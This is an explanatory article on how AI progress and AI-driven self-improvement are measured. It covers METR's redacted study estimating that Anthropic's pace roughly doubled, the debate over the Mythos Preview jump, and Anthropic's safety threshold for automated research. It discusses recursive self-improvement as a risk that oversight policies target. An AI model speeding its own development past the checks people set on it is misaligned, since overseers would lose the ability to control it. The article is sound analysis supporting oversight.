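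Some of a new model's measured gain can also come from testers spending more to run it on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this for time horizons by capping the cost of the AI's work relative to a person's. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest caps. This is good evidence that spending doesn't explain the trend, although AI may succeed more often on tasks that happen to be cheap, which would make its work look cheaper than it is.

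Testers don't measure every model, and they often publish results long after a release. In May 2026, METR had no time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If an important model is missing, progress seems to stall and then jump when the next result appears. More frequent releases can make progress look faster. To check for this, Epoch repeated its analysis with values filled in for every day between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

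Leaving out unreleased models distorts the measured rate of progress when the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes. If developers always released their best model six months after finishing it, the public record would be out of date but would show the right rate. If the delay fell from six months to three over the course of a year, the public would see 15 months of progress in 12, and progress would look 25% faster than it was. If the delay grew, progress would look slower than it was, which could hide a real acceleration.

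In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that public models alone could suggest that Anthropic's rate of improvement hadn't changed apart from one jump at Mythos. Including unreleased models helped raise the estimate of the company's speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### An audit of the evidence

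Costa's audit began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, which required models with both measured capability and known training compute. Costa chose 62 systems, partly for their historical importance, and used evidence up to August 12, 2026.

| Public information | Systems |
|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 43 |
| METR time horizon | 26 |
| Both | 7 |

All 35 open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. The seven systems with both figures are far too few to show how much of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs. They also aren't a random sample, because companies choose whether to disclose compute.

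Linking old and new tests also needs more data. With seven shared models, the comparison between METR's versions could reliably detect only differences in growth rates of at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models. Whether two tests seem to agree can also depend on the scale used. Six models took both MMLU, an older knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The differences between models were almost the same size on both tests when measured in log-odds, but about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points.

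Costa doesn't rule out forecasting, but a forecast should specify the test version, the budget and the method used to link old scores to new ones. Its margin of error should allow for mistakes in all three, because a smooth curve through the scores captures only part of the uncertainty.

### The falling price of a fixed level

The best models are getting better, and, separately, a given level of performance is getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five tests of mathematics, science and games. It is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, counting both the price per token and how much text the model used.

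In one example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The 75% is adjusted to give no credit for guessing, and corresponds to 81.25% of answers being correct. The cost per question fell at a rate of nearly 100-fold a year, much faster than the average.

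The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an average drop of 66% a quarter at that point (about 75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year). One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster in mathematics (50% to 52% a quarter) than in games (39% to 43%).

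Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024. Epoch earlier estimated that token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Measuring progress in dollars avoids part of the scale problem, since halving a price means the same thing whether it starts at a dollar or a cent. But the capability being priced is still defined by a test score, which developers can raise by training for the test. Customers also get the full savings in these figures only if they keep switching to the cheapest model. And falling prices don't mean that the best models are improving. Competition and cheaper hardware could keep making today's capabilities cheaper for years even if no developer ever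 built a better model.

### Rate and level

How capable the best models are doesn't show how fast they are improving. GPT-4 was the best model in the world for about a year, while the record on Epoch's index barely moved. In the first eight months of the Remote Labor Index, the best score grew more than sixfold, but the best agent still failed five projects out of six.

Two tests can also give similar rates of improvement but different levels of capability. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long a person would need for the WeirdML test's tasks, and finds that models' horizons double every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). METR's estimate of 129 days, or 4.2 months, falls within that interval. But Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 on METR's test, and GPT-4 has 24 minutes on WeirdML and 3.5 on METR's. An employer can't tell from the doubling time which of those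 levels is closer to the work they need done.

Estimating current capability from a past rate of change requires a reliable starting point and the assumption that the rate has held. The last model in Epoch AI's trend is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and no model in the data up to the end of August beat it. Extending the trend to December 3 gives a predicted record of 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. At 14 points a year, that interval covers more than eight months of progress, which is too wide to show how good Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is, so evaluators still have to test those models directly.

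## Testing for self-improvement separately

Faster progress is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused part of the speedup. To establish that, an evaluator has to estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If new staff and better data would have raised the pace to 12 points without AI, AI accounts for 8 of the 10 extra points, or 80% of the acceleration. If they would have raised it to 18 points, AI accounts for 20%.

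### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct approach is to test models on pieces of AI research. In a recurring test at Anthropic, each new model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

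These results show that the models could help with research, but not how much they did. A company's engineers have presumably already made most of the easy improvements to the code it uses, and slow code may not be what limits the research. The tests are also becoming too easy. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

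Company records show what staff and models produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A simplified version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

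research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If a is one third, output doubles. But if half of the new code is padding, the useful increase is only fourfold, so output doubles when a is one half and rises by about 60% when a is one third.

A comment on Kwa's post describes a stricter limit, in which every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the output of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise would require researchers to use more code for each result, for example by testing more ideas.

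Controlled studies compare how long people take with and without AI. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, who greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. A follow-up study (METR, 2026) included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Among the new developers, the measured effect was only 4%, with a confidence interval of −15% to +9%, which includes zero.

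The true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. People who rely heavily on AI have the most reason to avoid tasks they might have to do without it. METR (2026) now considers this method unreliable. Even a reliable result would measure the speed-up in open-source programming, not in research at a frontier developer.

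Staff surveys are quick but hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a later survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months' work on its harness. Todd notes that Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers.

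A break in the trend of a company's scores shows when progress sped up. If staff began relying on a new model around then, its help is a plausible cause, but so is anything else that changed in the same months.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR combined several of these kinds of evidence in a study of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, gains in algorithmic efficiency and records of how Anthropic's staff used AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

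Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The main public evidence is a trend break in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link the internal tests to Epoch's public ones, so values on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, then divide the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

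METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reported that the data include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, most of them close to 2. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on clearly specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

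The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, so that part of the later rise was catching up. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's gains look smaller by comparison. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

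METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has been using more of it all along, but steady growth would only have sustained the old pace of progress. To explain a faster pace, that growth would have had to speed up, and METR ruled this out using Anthropic's figures on training compute. The finding doesn't by itself rule out faster growth in the computing power available for experiments.

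METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If we round the speed-up to twofold, that matches the example at the start of this section, in which the pace would have risen from 10 points a year to 12 without AI. The public evidence is mainly interviews and timing. Researchers described large gains from AI in their own areas, and the trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that such causes can't explain why it has lasted.

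The evidence for the 80% figure is much weaker than the evidence that progress sped up at all. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain, and readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it. An outsider can be fairly confident that AI made a real contribution, but shouldn't treat the estimate of its size as a measurement.

People still lead the research. METR found that AI working by itself could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. Both findings can be true if that quarter was mostly simpler projects.

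METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, because it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says it may also have underestimated it, because some growth rates have risen further recently and because the index sometimes misses real gains. For example, growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

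Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also describes some procedural problems with the study. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

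In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

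### How 12-fold productivity can mean a twofold speed-up

In informal polls on Slack, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company, as Infobae explains.

But the estimates don't contradict METR's figure, even if every one of them is accurate. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

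1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

This equals 2 when s is 6/11, or about 55%. For example, a project that used to take 11 weeks might have involved 6 weeks of coding and analysis and 5 weeks of planning, meetings and waiting for experiments. With AI, the coding and analysis take half a week, so the whole project takes five and a half weeks.

The table applies the same formula to Anthropic staff's estimates for successive models. It is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real value of s and the surveys used different questions and averages.

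| Model in use | Staff estimate | Total if s = 30% | Total if s = 55% | Total if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Best internal model, October | about 12 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

With s at 55%, staff estimates rise sixfold down the table, but the total speed-up rises by less than half. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the total speed-up would be only 2.2-fold. To reach a fourfold speed-up at the same 12-fold productivity, AI would have to help with about 82% of the work. An evaluator who wants to know whether progress will accelerate further should therefore focus more on which tasks still depend on people than on the next staff estimate.

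The 12-fold figure may also be too high. One of the researchers Rodriguez quotes describes finding promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas at once and see which work. Someone who does that may honestly report ten times the output, but a person with less time would have skipped most of the extra experiments, and they are probably worth less on average.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of a productivity gain. By this definition, a company has a fourfold gain if it would be equally happy to trade its AI for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much. A survey using this definition would probably produce much lower estimates, which would be easier to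 compare with the company's rate of progress.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's previous trend. By one estimate, it represented more than eight months of progress in two months on the company's index. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the trend of earlier Opus models. Sceptics have good reason to think that most of the jump came from Mythos Preview's size rather than AI's help with research. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, and if AI's help had produced better research methods, the smaller Opus model should have scored above its trend too.

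AI's help is also unlikely to explain the whole jump, because only models that already existed could have helped to build Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, which gives a total speed-up of about 1.4 times in the 55% example. But making eight months of progress in two is a fourfold speed-up. Todd likewise concluded that AI's help was probably not enough to account for Mythos.

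The philosopher Toby Ord applies this objection to METR's study. A much larger training run usually brings a one-off gain, and after allowing for one with Mythos, Ord finds that scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In rough terms, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 over the past year, about 5 of the 19 would have to come from the one-off gain, leaving 14. Such a gain is possible even if computing power hasn't grown faster over the long run, because a developer can use its steadily growing resources for one very large run instead of several smaller ones.

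Ord's reading is plausible, and even if it is right, there has been some acceleration. The strongest evidence against a single jump is the scores of the newer unreleased models, which thezvi considers incompatible with it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That should carry some weight because METR had data that Ord didn't, but readers have to trust a judgement they can't test.

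Later models of the same size as Mythos could help show what caused the jump. If they improve at the old rate, the jump was probably a one-off gain from scale. If they keep improving at the new rate without a matching increase in training compute, something other than scale is driving the progress. AI's help would then be a leading explanation, though better data and new methods would also be possible.

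### Two definitions in one safety policy

A company's safety policy can set a danger threshold by what a model can do or by how fast progress has become. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy does both. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if its pace of progress doubles, or it expects it to, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

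The pace test also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to accelerate progress further. The policy stresses that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the 55% example, a company whose models doubled staff productivity on the tasks the models helped with would be well below the threshold.

Anthropic's latest published ratings, from November 2026, differ according to the definition and the evidence used.

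| Question | Anthropic's answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Could Claude Mythos 5.2 replace all research staff? | It does not seem close | November 9 |
| Has Mythos 5.2 met the threshold? | No, but this is uncertain | November 9 |
| Has the company met the threshold, counting what it expects from future models? | Yes | November 10 |

The first two answers come from the system card for Mythos 5.2, and the third comes from an amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. The answers are consistent, because a company can double its pace of progress while people still do nearly half of the work. Conversely, a model that could replace every researcher might speed up progress only slightly at first if the company lacked the computing power to run more experiments.

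Counting expected progress lets a company take precautions earlier. Benchmark scores reflect past research, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act too late. But a rating that includes expected progress is harder to check. Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown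 calls* reports that METR publicly said the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A policy with a threshold of 2 therefore needs a rule for what to do when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, and a company that acts only when its best estimate exceeds 2 could easily act too late.

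On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants similar rules across the industry because, he says, AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

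The wait should slow progress only slightly, since staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make progress 10% faster, 14 days without it would delay progress by about a day and a half. The wait could also help Anthropic measure what each new model adds, by comparing how much its researchers get done just before and just after they start using it. That would be better evidence than a Slack poll, although two weeks is short for research and the comparison would leave out what older models contribute.

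### What capability implies about self-improvement

A model has to be good at some part of AI research before it can speed that research up. If the best available models fail at coding, analysis and experiment design even in a good harness, AI must be contributing little to progress. Weak research ability can therefore rule out rapid self-improvement, provided the testers have tried hard enough to get the models' best performance.

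AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it, so a finding that no model can replace a researcher doesn't rule out a large speed-up. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this.

High scores on research tasks don't establish self-improvement either. A company may use a very capable model mainly to serve customers, or its researchers may spend most of their time waiting for training runs. METR saw no sign of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

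The rate of self-improvement is also a limited guide to how good a released model is at other work. If AI has caused most of a twofold speed-up, Anthropic's internal models must be very useful for at least some kinds of research. But Fable 5.2 customers don't have those internal models, and the abilities that help with research may matter little elsewhere. Models' abilities can also be uneven. In METR's other autumn tests, models completed checkable tasks that take people about a week, but they designed no AI evaluations that METR's researchers found useful. A company deciding whether to give Fable 5.2 its accounts or legal work would learn almost nothing from Anthropic's rate of self-improvement, and would have to test the model on that work.
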